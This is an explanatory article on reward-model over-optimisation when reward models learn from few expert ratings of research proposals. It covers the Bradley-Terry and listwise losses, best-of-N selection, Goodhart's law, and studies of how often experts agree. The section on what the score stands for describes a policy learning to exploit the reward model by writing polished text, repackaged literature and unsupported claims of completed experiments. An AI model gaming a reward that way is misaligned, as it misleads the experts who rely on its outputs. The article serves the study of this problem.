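# Over-optimisation of reward models trained on few expert preferences

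## Reward models, expert ratings and the gap between proxy and goal

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how highly a person would rate an AI system's output. Developers train it on outputs that people have already judged, then use its scores in place of further human judgment, either to pick the best of many outputs or to train the system that writes them. If the picking or training goes far enough, a higher score no longer means a better output, which researchers call over-optimisation. This risk is especially hard to manage when only experts can judge the work, as with research proposals, because the reward model has to learn their preferences from the few ratings they have time to give, which may number in the tens and reach a few thousand at most.

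Suppose an AI system writes 80 research proposals, and the only researcher qualified to judge them has time to read five. If she picks five at random, she has a one-in-sixteen chance of including the best one. A reward model trained on her earlier ratings could score all 80 in minutes and pick the top five for her to read. This makes good use of her time if the model's predictions are good, but if they are poor, she gets five proposals that scored well because of the model's errors and never reads the other 75, which might have revealed those errors.

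### Why research ideas need expert judges

A computer can automatically check some kinds of work, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) call tasks without such a check "fuzzy", including diplomacy, moral philosophy and alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend).

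A research proposal is hard to judge because the research that would settle its worth has not been done yet. Even after a project is finished, people can disagree about whether the result mattered. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, a system that trains an idea generator to suit a particular researcher, point out that a judge has to weigh the proposed contribution against the existing literature, and that no single criterion of correctness captures what a researcher prefers. AI safety research poses a further difficulty because some of it consists of forecasting the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet, as Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) note in *TASTE*, a benchmark of researchers' preferences between proposals. Evaluators therefore rely on the opinions of people who know the field, and they want those opinions early because a poor choice of direction can waste a great deal of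 time.

People could judge each of the 80 proposals, but a model produces such outputs faster than anyone can read them. Ye and Benton study this problem, which is different from that of outputs that may be too difficult for any human to judge. In the TASTE project, Baig and colleagues gave researchers 90 minutes for a batch of fifteen proposals. At that pace, the 80 would take eight hours, and a training run may need scores for a hundred thousand outputs.

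### From ratings to a reward model

These reward models are trained on expert ratings, which are scores or rankings that a qualified person gives to outputs. The researchers in TASTE gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and those in TIGER used a five-point scale from −2 to 2. An expert can rate a proposal without being able to write a better one. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could produce it.

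Lambert adds that in practice almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps scores as supplementary data. Developers turn ratings into preference pairs, each made of two outputs and a label marking the one the rater prefers. Proposals rated 4 and 2 make a pair, but two proposals rated 3 do not. Five proposals yield up to ten pairs, but all of them come from the same five readings. If the expert misread one proposal, the mistake may affect four of the pairs.

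The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, the score r. To connect scores with preferences, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If proposal A scores one point more than proposal B, the predicted chance that the expert prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself and is not directly comparable with a 4.2 from another reward model.

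Training uses the same formula in reverse. For each preference pair, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the label:

loss = −log P(preferred output over rejected output)

The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred proposal one point above the other, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 1.31 when it scores the preferred proposal one point below. The program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. Each pair's effect on the adjustment depends on how much probability the model gave to the wrong proposal, so pairs ranked in the wrong order have the largest effect.

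The loss never reaches zero, though, so the program can always lower it a little by widening the gap on a pair that the model already orders correctly. With a few hundred pairs and billions of weights, the model can end up fitting chance features of those particular proposals with great confidence. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that developers typically train reward models for only one pass through the data to avoid this.

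The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that an expert's preferences can be represented by giving each proposal a single score. If she prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that she prefers A to C 88% of the time. Real preferences need not fit this pattern. A researcher might prefer A to B because it is more original, B to C because it is easier to carry out, and C to A because its question is more important. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Lambert lists other ways preferences depart from the formula: they drift during labelling, they depend on how the question is framed, and they have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. He still regards the formula as a useful approximation, and it remains the standard one.

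Developers can also skip the training and use a prompted judge, a language model asked to score or compare proposals. This is attractive when ratings are scarce, because developers can use the few they have to check the judge. Lambert reports that prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models, though they are cheaper to set up. Either kind can be called a "taste model" when it is used to predict which research ideas experts prefer.

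Expert preference data is scarce. An example budget in Lambert's lecture allots roughly a million prompts to preference training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) generated 100,000 comparisons and used a large reward model to label them because human labels cost too much. Gu and colleagues had 2,000 rated research ideas per researcher, five for each request, giving at most 4,000 pairs of ideas that answer the same request.

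Datasets for testing models are even smaller. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. TASTE, by Baig and colleagues, contains 92 pairs filtered from ten researchers' ratings of 135 proposals.

### Selecting and training against the score

The model that generates the proposals is called the policy. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe uses for reward models' scores at several stages, from choosing a language model's training data to ranking its finished answers.

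The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which generates N outputs, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Picking the top proposal out of 80, for example, is best-of-80. This method selects among the policy's outputs without changing the policy itself.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates proposals, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring proposals more likely. This cycle repeats many times. When the scores come from a model of human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

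Both methods change which outputs are likely, and researchers usually measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, the probability ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm over everything the new policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

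Suppose half of a policy's proposals were about new benchmarks and half about theory, and after training the split is 90 to 10. If nothing else about the proposals has changed, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. An unchanged policy would give zero. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number (0.51 nats here), so KL divergence is not a true distance, although people often call it one.

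For best-of-N there is a short formula, which Gao and colleagues use in their experiments:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from ranking outputs by reward model score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. Ordinary sampling spreads outputs evenly over that range. Keeping the best of N multiplies the density at u by N·u^(N−1), so an output at the top becomes N times as likely and one near the bottom is almost never selected. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs gives the formula.

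At N = 10, the divergence is 2.30 − 0.90, or 1.4 nats. It is 3.4 nats for best-of-80 and about 5.9 for best-of-1,000, so it grows slowly as N increases. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that these figures are upper bounds. The derivation assumes that no output comes up twice. If a policy wrote the same proposal every time, the divergence would be zero for any N.

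In reinforcement learning, developers often use KL divergence to limit how far a policy moves from its starting point, as well as to measure that distance. They train the policy to maximise its average score minus β times its divergence from the starting policy, where β is a number they choose. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, but the penalty does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

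### What the score stands for

Suppose the reward model gives one of the 80 proposals the highest score. The researcher reads it, decides that the experiment could not answer the question it was designed for, and rates it 2 out of 5. A colleague runs the project anyway, and it turns out to be very important. The reward model's score is the proxy, the number that selection or training maximises. The 2 is the expert's judgment, and the project's outcome is the best available evidence of the idea's real worth. All of these can disagree, and improving one need not improve the others.

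The researcher can check the proxy at any time by rating more proposals and comparing her ratings with the proxy's. The usual test is pair accuracy, the share of preference pairs that the proxy orders as the expert did. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers want a policy that writes good outputs, and training against a model that classifies pairs well may not produce one.

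Checking whether the expert's judgments are right is much slower, because somebody has to do the research. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can predict which directions researchers will pursue, measures agreement with those choices but does not claim that agreement means quality. A proposal that matches nothing researchers did might still be a valuable direction they passed over. Baig and colleagues likewise treat expert preference as a proxy for one aspect of research judgment. A reward model that predicted the expert's ratings perfectly would also repeat her mistakes.

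Over-optimisation concerns the gap between the proxy and the judgment it stands for. The general idea goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. Gao and colleagues quote the common version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

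A reward model's score can track an expert's opinion fairly well until someone uses it to select proposals or train a policy. Selecting the highest-scoring of 80 proposals favours those the expert would like, but also those the model overrates. Training can make this worse because the policy can learn to write whatever the model overrates. For research ideas, Gu and colleagues suggest that this is likely to include polished descriptions, repackaged literature and unsupported claims of completed experiments.

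The proxy stands in for a judgment that researchers call the gold reward. Over-optimisation is the stage at which a rising proxy score no longer brings more gold reward, or begins to reduce it. A proxy score that exaggerates the improvement is not by itself evidence of over-optimisation, since the outputs may still be getting better. Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward first rises and then falls as optimisation continues.

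Drawing such a curve requires measuring gold reward repeatedly during the run. In many experiments, a larger model provides these measurements. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, and Ye and Benton used a stronger language model in place of the human expert. When the gold reward is a real researcher's opinion, every point on the curve takes up scarce expert time, as the training data did. The choice of researcher also matters. Baig and colleagues note that experts often disagree about hard-to-verify work, which leaves it unclear what the ground truth should be.

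## How far experts agree about research ideas

When two experts disagree about which of two proposals is better, a reward model trained on both experts' preferences gets contradictory labels. The agreement rate is the share of preference pairs on which a second expert prefers the same proposal as the first. Two people choosing at random would agree on 50% of pairs on average.

Published agreement rates for research ideas are often not far above that. Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked researchers in natural-language processing to judge ideas written by people and language models, and *ResearchCube* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing research ideas, gives the researchers' pairwise agreement as 56.1%. For *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 experts voted between AI-generated ideas. On the 3,888 comparisons that at least two experts judged, they agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time. Reviewers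 of conference submissions agree only slightly more often. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that reviewers ordered pairs of submissions the same way 61.0% of the time.

Individual scores vary just as widely. Experts rated the novelty of 98 of Si and colleagues' ideas from 1 to 10, and according to *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), two experts gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) estimates the reliability of the same ratings by splitting each idea's reviewers into two groups and correlating the groups' average scores. The correlation, ρ, was 0.262. Most of the ideas had only two reviewers, so this is roughly the correlation between one reviewer and another. The Spearman-Brown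 formula predicts how reliable the average would become with k times as many reviewers:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Doubling the reviewers gives a reliability of 0.415, with a 95% interval from 0.113 to 0.605. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take about eleven reviewers per idea, so 2,000 ratings would cover only about 180 ideas.

Averaging works better for comparing systems that generate ideas than for judging individual ideas. *Ideation Arena* varied its panel, and its ranking of systems stayed stable because each system's position depends on many votes. A reward model for research ideas has to learn about individual proposals, which usually have a handful of ratings each at best.

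Some studies report high agreement. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experts agreed on 80.0% of comparisons about which proposal would be cited more and on 86.7% about which was more original. These questions are narrower than "which is better?". The sample was also small. The experts had only 15 comparisons in common, and agreement on 12 of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

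In a larger study, experts agreed about as much on the significance of review comments as on their correctness, once chance agreement was taken into account. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged comments that human and AI reviewers had made on papers in *Nature*-family journals. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. The raw agreement rates were further apart, at 85.8% for correctness and 59.9% for significance, mostly because of how the ratings were spread. Judges who call about nine comments in ten correct will agree about 80% of the time by chance, while chance agreement was rarer for significance, which was rated on a three-level scale.

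### How TASTE raised agreement

In TASTE, Baig and colleagues tried to get better labels by changing how experts gave their ratings. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 used these to infer questions that might have prompted such projects. The team chose 45 of these prompts, had the model write new proposals for each, and kept three per prompt, for a total of 135. An AI grader had already removed many of the weaker candidates, which may have made the remaining ones harder to tell apart.

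The ten raters had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety research. Four of them rated the proposals for each prompt, using a rubric in which 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant what a research fellow might suggest over lunch, and 5 meant what an experienced full-time researcher might propose. Raters also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each prompt. The instructions told them to mark two proposals as roughly equal if they could not honestly choose.

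The four raters first worked alone through five prompts at a time, spending about six minutes on each proposal. They then split into two pairs. Each pair spent 60 minutes discussing its disagreements over the five prompts, after which each rater could revise their own scores. The partners did not have to agree.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each rater with the two people in the other discussion pair. This kept partners who had persuaded each other from inflating the result. For proposals written for the same prompt, the agreement rates were:

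| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only among raters who reported strong confidence, not overall. The often-cited improvement from 53% to 68% combines the effect of discussion with the effect of excluding less confident raters. Discussion may have made confidence more informative, since a rater who still feels sure after hearing a colleague's objections may have better grounds for it. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, which suggests that the conversation added something the individual scores did not contain.

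The 68% comes from 58 comparisons. Even if these were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 56% to 80%. Seven raters gave strong-confidence ratings after discussion. All seven agreed with others more often on those ratings than on their solo ratings, but for six of them this is based on eight or fewer comparisons each.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Agreement rose to 83%, but only 18 comparisons remained. To get more, they also paired proposals written for different prompts, since all the scores used the same scale. Often no other rater had scored both proposals in such a pair, so they drew one score for each proposal from the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. On these pairs, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

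The filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. Agreement was 77% on the 85 pairs where the other raters' scores did not tie.

That 77% depends on several choices. Dropping different pairs to meet the limit gives agreement of 70% to 82%. Without the four most repeated proposals, 52 pairs remain and agreement is about 70%. In their project summary, Baig and colleagues also report 83% agreement on a stricter measure, but it covers only the 50 of 92 pairs where a single other rater had scored both proposals. The team also tested its filters on the same ratings that produced the 77%, so agreement might be lower in new ratings.

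The labels also come mostly from two of the ten raters, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92. Four raters supplied none because they gave no confident ratings that passed the filters, although their scores still helped to check the others' labels. A reward model trained on these pairs would mostly learn the preferences of two researchers.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model, Fable 5, to summarise 129 disagreements and give each one a main cause. Because a model sorted the cases, the shares are approximate:

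| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
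| Other causes | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and unclear fit with the prompt make up 28% of the disagreements. Clearer proposals and more reading time could prevent many of these, and a short list of related papers could help with the 9% where one rater did not know about earlier work. Disagreements over how well a technique will generalise are harder to settle, because somebody would have to run the experiment. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow specialities, where their expectations should be better informed.

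The 21% of disagreements that come from different priorities may not go away. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step that later work could build on. Her partner thought the idea lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. They explained their reasons and understood each other, but neither changed their ranking.

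These causes affect a reward model differently. If an expert misreads a proposal, the resulting label is an error, and enough further ratings will outweigh it. But more ratings won't resolve a disagreement between experts who have different priorities; they only give a more precise estimate of how experts are divided.

### The cost of a reliable label

The published times give a rough cost. The 45 prompts make nine groups of five, and four raters each spent 90 minutes rating and 60 minutes discussing every group:

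9 groups × 4 raters × 2.5 hours = 90 expert hours

Producing the 92 final pairs took 90 hours, or about one hour per pair, not counting recruitment or the time raters spent learning the rubric. Discussion took 36 of those hours. At the same rate, 1,000 pairs would take one researcher about 25 forty-hour weeks.

Most of the rating time went into scores that were filtered out of the benchmark. The 90 hours covered four raters' final scores on each of 135 proposals, or 540 scores at ten minutes each. A larger project could get more pairs per hour by pairing each proposal with every other one the same rater has scored, but independent information would grow much more slowly than the number of pairs.

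Skipping discussion and confidence ratings saves money but may leave little to learn from. Baig and colleagues also collected comparisons of roughly 500-word proposals without either step, and agreement was around 50%.

### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Noisy labels also make it harder to tell how good a reward model is. Suppose every pair has one correct answer, and each expert independently gives it with probability q. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

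agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 77% gives a q of about 0.87. A reward model that always gave the correct answer would then match only about 87% of the experts' labels, because the other 13% would be wrong. The same calculation for other agreement rates gives:

| Ratings | Agreement | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| TASTE, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Ideation Arena | 56.8% | 68% |
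| Conference reviewers (Bao and colleagues) | 61% | 73% |
| TASTE, strong confidence after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| TASTE, final pairs | 77% | 87% |

Label errors pull lower scores towards 50% too. With a q of 0.87, a reward model that judged 70% of pairs correctly would score about 65%. The best AI model on TASTE scored 60%, which probably understates how often it was right if the simple model holds.

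An automated judge can agree with an expert more often than a second expert does. A perfect predictor disagrees with an expert only when that expert is wrong, whereas a mistake by either of two experts can make them disagree. The formula gives 87% agreement between a perfect predictor and an expert when two experts agree 77% of the time. *Navigating Ideation Space* argues, however, that an automated judge cannot be expected to agree with an expert more than experts agree with one another.

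The best possible score of 87% is uncertain. With 85 pairs, sampling error alone means the agreement rate could be from about 68% to 86%, which would put that score between 80% and 92%. The true range is wider because some pairs share proposals.

The formula also treats all pairs as equally difficult. If half of them were so easy that every expert got them right, experts would have to agree on 54% of the difficult half to bring overall agreement to 77%. They would then get about 64% of the difficult half right, and the best possible score would be 82%. TASTE has an error in the opposite direction, because its labels came from confident raters, while the people who checked them could have any level of confidence. If the checkers were right 80% of the time, the labels would need to be right 95% of the time to produce 77% agreement.

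Experts can also make the same mistakes. If fluent writing impresses all of them, they will agree more often without judging the ideas any better, and a reward model can score well by learning the same preference.

The most serious problem is the assumption that each pair has one correct answer. Suppose half the experts always choose the more original proposal and half choose the more practical one, and these are different proposals in 46% of pairs. Two experts chosen at random will agree 77% of the time, even though neither has made a mistake. A reward model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most 77% of their labels, while a separate model for each kind of expert could match all of them. The agreement rate is the same as in the first calculation, so we cannot tell from it whether the experts are making errors or want different things.

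### When experts disagree with themselves

Asking the same person the same question twice removes the effect of differences in values between experts. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas in each of two sessions, a median of 24 days apart. Six ideas in each session came from an AI system. The seventh was a control idea, which the team took from a published paper close to each participant's field and rewrote in the same format as the AI ideas. It appeared in both sessions, but participants did not know they would see it again.

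The evidence that experts become more generous over time is weak. In the first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 57 researchers and 7,182 ratings, the control idea's overall score rose by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (P = 0.005). That analysis excluded three participants for extremely inconsistent ratings. The revised version kept all participants and covered 63 researchers and 7,938 ratings. The rise shrank to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.121). In a separate test, 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by only 0.13 points, which was also within the range of chance.

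There is better evidence that individual scores are unstable. The intraclass correlation between a researcher's two ratings of the control idea, which would be 1 if the two ratings always matched, was 0.72 in the first version and 0.59 in the revised one. In the first version, about 95% of changes in rating fell between −2.5 and +3.7 points, so a researcher could give the same idea a 4 one month and a 7 the next.

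A general rise in an expert's scores can reverse a preference pair that combines ratings from different sessions. It does not affect a pair rated in a single session, because only the gap between the two scores matters. TASTE's raters worked between March and June 2026, and 74 of its 92 pairs join proposals from different prompts, some of which a rater may have scored weeks apart. Random changes in individual scores can reverse any pair, although the two-point gap gives some protection.

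The researchers' priorities appeared to change less than their scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of eight criteria, including originality, clarity and ease of implementation, contributed to the overall rating, and found no significant change between sessions.

They also tested whether the first set of ratings could improve the ideas in the second. Using ratings from 41 faculty members, they adjusted a language model's scores to match the faculty's, then used the adjusted scores to choose six new ideas for each participant from a pool of 100. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the originals, but the unchanged control idea rose by 0.44. After the team subtracted each participant's own change on the control idea, the difference was −0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Without that control, the team could have mistaken a change in the raters' standards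 for an improvement in the system. The adjustment may still have helped by a few tenths of a point, since a correction based on one control idea per person is noisy.

### What filtering leaves out

TASTE's filters select pairs on which one rater felt confident and saw a large difference. On 16 of the final 92 pairs, most of the other raters' scores went against that rater's preference. The pairs that pass are still mostly the easier ones to judge, so a reward model trained on them would learn little about close decisions.

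A reward model trained on these pairs would learn especially little about the best proposals. Across both rounds of TASTE, raters gave a 5 in only 20 of 1,071 overall scores, and only two of the 50 proposals in the final pairs got a 5 from the rater who labelled the pair. The pairs therefore contain far more information about what separates a weak proposal from an average one than about what makes a proposal outstanding. But picking the best of 80 proposals usually means choosing between several that already look good.

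Filtering for agreement could also favour familiar ideas. Bao and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, and collected 25,139 sets of ratings. When deciding whether they would adopt a hypothesis, scientists gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they considered those less novel. If most experts share these preferences, they will tend to agree about safe and familiar proposals, and filtering for agreement may discard unusual ones.

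Some of the discarded ideas could be very important. Experts may disagree about a proposal because it depends on an assumption that only some of them accept, and if that assumption is right, most of the field may be overlooking a good project. However, none of these studies tracked how disputed proposals turned out, and many disputes have less interesting causes. In TASTE, 17% of disputes came from someone misreading the text.

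A project could use the records of the discussions to separate these cases. It could drop a label if the rater admits to having misread the proposal, but keep both labels if the raters still disagree after explaining their reasons. It would also need to record who gave each label, since pooling the two raters' labels would make a real difference in priorities look like noise.

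## Predicting an expert's preferences from few ratings

A research group with expert ratings can train a reward model on them, or it can prompt an existing language model to judge, giving it the rating instructions and perhaps some examples. The group also has to decide whether to predict one person's preferences or those of several people together. Trained models have predicted experts' preferences better than prompted ones when researchers compared them on the same test set, but training needs far more ratings.

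### Training on one researcher's ratings

In TIGER, Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each researcher. They took 400 requests for research ideas submitted to a service called Hypogenic AI. Five language models contributed 400 ideas each, or five per request. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas without knowing which model had written each one. When working alone, TASTE's raters spent six minutes on each proposal. At that rate, 2,000 ratings would take 200 hours, although shorter ideas would take less time.

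Each reward model started from Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights. The team kept those weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA, along with the output layer. This makes it harder for the model to memorise the ideas it was trained on. The team trained the reward models on 320 requests and tested them on a separate validation set of 80.

The Bradley-Terry formula handles ratings as separate pairs. TIGER instead compares all five ideas for a request at once, with what is known as a listwise loss. The training program first turns the researcher's ratings, y, into target shares that add up to 100%:

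target share of idea j = exp(y_j / T) / Σ_k exp(y_k / T)

T is a constant that controls how strongly the shares favour the top idea, and Gu and colleagues set it to 0.5. If a researcher rates five ideas 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, their target shares are about 85%, 12%, 1.6%, 1.6% and 0.2%. The program applies the same formula to the reward model's own scores to get predicted shares, then compares the two:

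ranking loss = −Σ_j (target share of j) × log(predicted share of j)

In this example, the loss is 1.61 if the model gives all five ideas the same score. It falls to its minimum of 0.53 when the gaps between the model's scores match the gaps between the ratings. Swapping the scores of the best two ideas then raises the loss to 2.00, but swapping the scores of the worst idea and one of the ideas rated 0 raises it only to 0.56. Training therefore penalises ranking mistakes more at the top of the list than at the bottom, which suits a model used to pick the best idea.

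The loss also gives ideas with equal ratings equal target shares, so the model learns from ties that a Bradley-Terry model would usually discard. The listwise loss discourages the overconfidence that the Bradley-Terry loss allows, since doubling every gap in this example would raise TIGER's loss from 0.53 to 0.75.

Like the Bradley-Terry formula, the ranking loss depends only on the gaps between scores. To keep scores on the researcher's scale, the program adds a second term, the Huber loss, which compares each score with the actual rating. An error e of up to one point gives a loss of e²/2, and a larger one gives |e| − 0.5. An error of three points therefore gives a loss of 2.5, rather than the 4.5 that e²/2 would give, so a single odd rating has less influence. The total is the ranking loss plus one-tenth of the average Huber loss.

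Training ran for up to 12 passes through the data, whereas Lambert describes a single pass as typical. To guard against overfitting, the team saved versions of the model during training and kept the one that did best on the validation requests, as measured by pair accuracy and by how often the idea the model scored highest was among the researcher's top-rated ideas.

### How well the individual models predict

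Gu and colleagues tested every reward model on both researchers' ratings. They also trained models on ratings of the same ideas by three language models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Pair accuracy on the 80 validation requests was:

| Source of training ratings | Accuracy on PhD 1's pairs | Accuracy on PhD 2's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
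| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each PhD researcher's own model predicted their preferences best, but the other researcher's model came close, scoring 1.9 points lower for PhD 1 and 5.3 points lower for PhD 2. Gu and colleagues give 95% intervals of about three points either way for similar comparisons on the language models' ratings. If the uncertainty is similar here, the difference for PhD 1 could easily be due to chance.

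The comparison also favours each researcher's own model. The team chose which version of PhD 1's model to keep by testing it on PhD 1's ratings of these same 80 requests, and chose PhD 2's model for its accuracy on PhD 2's ratings. This selection could account for part of the 1.9 points, and it means the models would probably score somewhat lower than 76.6% and 80.0% on new requests.

A more serious concern is that the reward models may have learned to identify which model generated each idea. The five generators range from Qwen3-8B, a small model, to the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. If a researcher usually prefers GPT-5.6 Sol's ideas, a reward model could order many pairs correctly just by detecting that generator's style. The same five generators produced the validation ideas, so the test would not expose this shortcut. The shortcut would also help explain why the two researchers' reward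 models are nearly interchangeable. A reward model that relied on it would be of little use for choosing among 80 proposals from a single generator. Ranking the ideas by generator alone would show how much of the accuracy the shortcut could explain.

The reward models trained on language models' ratings did much worse, so these ratings, though cheap, were a poor substitute for the researchers' own. The one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings did slightly worse than chance on PhD 2's pairs. The comparison is imperfect because the reward models trained on language models' ratings also read a review of the relevant literature. Those trained on the PhD researchers' ratings received only the request and the idea, although the researchers saw the literature when rating. Adding the literature might improve these models, since they had to predict judgments about novelty without the earlier work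 those judgments depended on.

### Learning from thousands of scientists

Few researchers will rate 2,000 ideas. Bao and colleagues instead trained on ratings from a survey in which 5,259 scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings, or about five each. In each set, a scientist scored one AI-generated hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true.

The team trained a language model called Qwen3-14B to predict all three scores. It placed each scientist's own hypotheses in the input, so that a single model could adjust its predictions to the person. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with an added margin:

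loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B − λm)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), A is the hypothesis the scientist rated higher, m is the gap between the two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap matters. If λ is 1 and the scientist rated A three points higher, the model has to score A three points higher to bring the loss down to 0.69. Without the margin, equal scores would give the same loss. The margin makes the loss depend on the size of the expert's preference as well as its direction.

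Training on all ten pairs from each scientist's five hypotheses made the model worse. It ordered about 90% of the training pairs correctly but fewer than 60% of the test pairs. Many of the ten pairs can be deduced from the others, so the model was trained repeatedly on the same few judgments. The team kept only the four pairs of hypotheses that each scientist ranked next to each other. Before removing ties, that gives fewer than 20,000 pairs for each quality, including any reserved for testing.

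On new pairs, the reward model for biology reached 69% accuracy on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The one for social science reached 64%, 62% and 67%. Three general-purpose reward models scored between 47% and 55%. Those models had learned people's preferences about AI outputs in general, which were almost no help in predicting which hypotheses scientists prefer.

We can't tell from Bao and colleagues' comparison with human reviewers whether their reward model would predict a biologist's ratings better than another biologist could. They conclude that their models match or exceed the consistency of the reviewers, who ordered pairs of conference submissions the same way 61.0% of the time. But the reviewers were comparing finished papers, often in computer science, while the reward models compared short hypotheses in biology or social science. The reviewer figure also measures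 agreement between different people, whereas the reward model predicted one scientist's ratings and could see that scientist's own ideas.

The team's results show that pooling data across fields can help when there are few ratings from the target group. Biology and social science had plenty of ratings, and their separate models usually beat a single model for all four fields. Chemistry supplied only 3% of the papers in the survey. A chemistry-only model got 48% of feasibility pairs right, about the same as guessing, while the general model got 59%. In medicine, which also had less data than biology, the general model was better on feasibility and probability but worse on novelty.

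The three qualities also conflict. In biology, a model trained only on novelty ordered 64% of novelty pairs correctly but only 45% of feasibility pairs. A single overall score has to trade one quality against the other, and experts may weigh them differently.

### One judge for everyone or one for each expert

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge should follow one expert or a mix of several. Its dataset, PBIG-DATA, contains about 3,000 scores that experts gave to 300 product ideas based on patents. The experts rated six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They often disagreed about exact scores but agreed more on coarse selections of ideas.

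Hirota and colleagues compared three versions of an automated judge. The first received only the scoring rubric. The second, the pooled judge, also received past scores from a mixture of experts, and the third, the individual judge, received past scores from the expert it was meant to predict. Individual judges matched their expert more closely than pooled judges did, for all six qualities and for models of different sizes. The more two experts agreed, the more similar their individual judges' written reasoning was, but the pooled judges did not show this pattern.

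This suggests that at least some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between the experts. If the disagreement were only random error, an expert's past scores would predict their next ones no better than anyone else's would. However, the experts may differ partly in how they use the scale. A judge can match a harsh expert more closely just by giving lower scores, without learning anything about which ideas that expert prefers.

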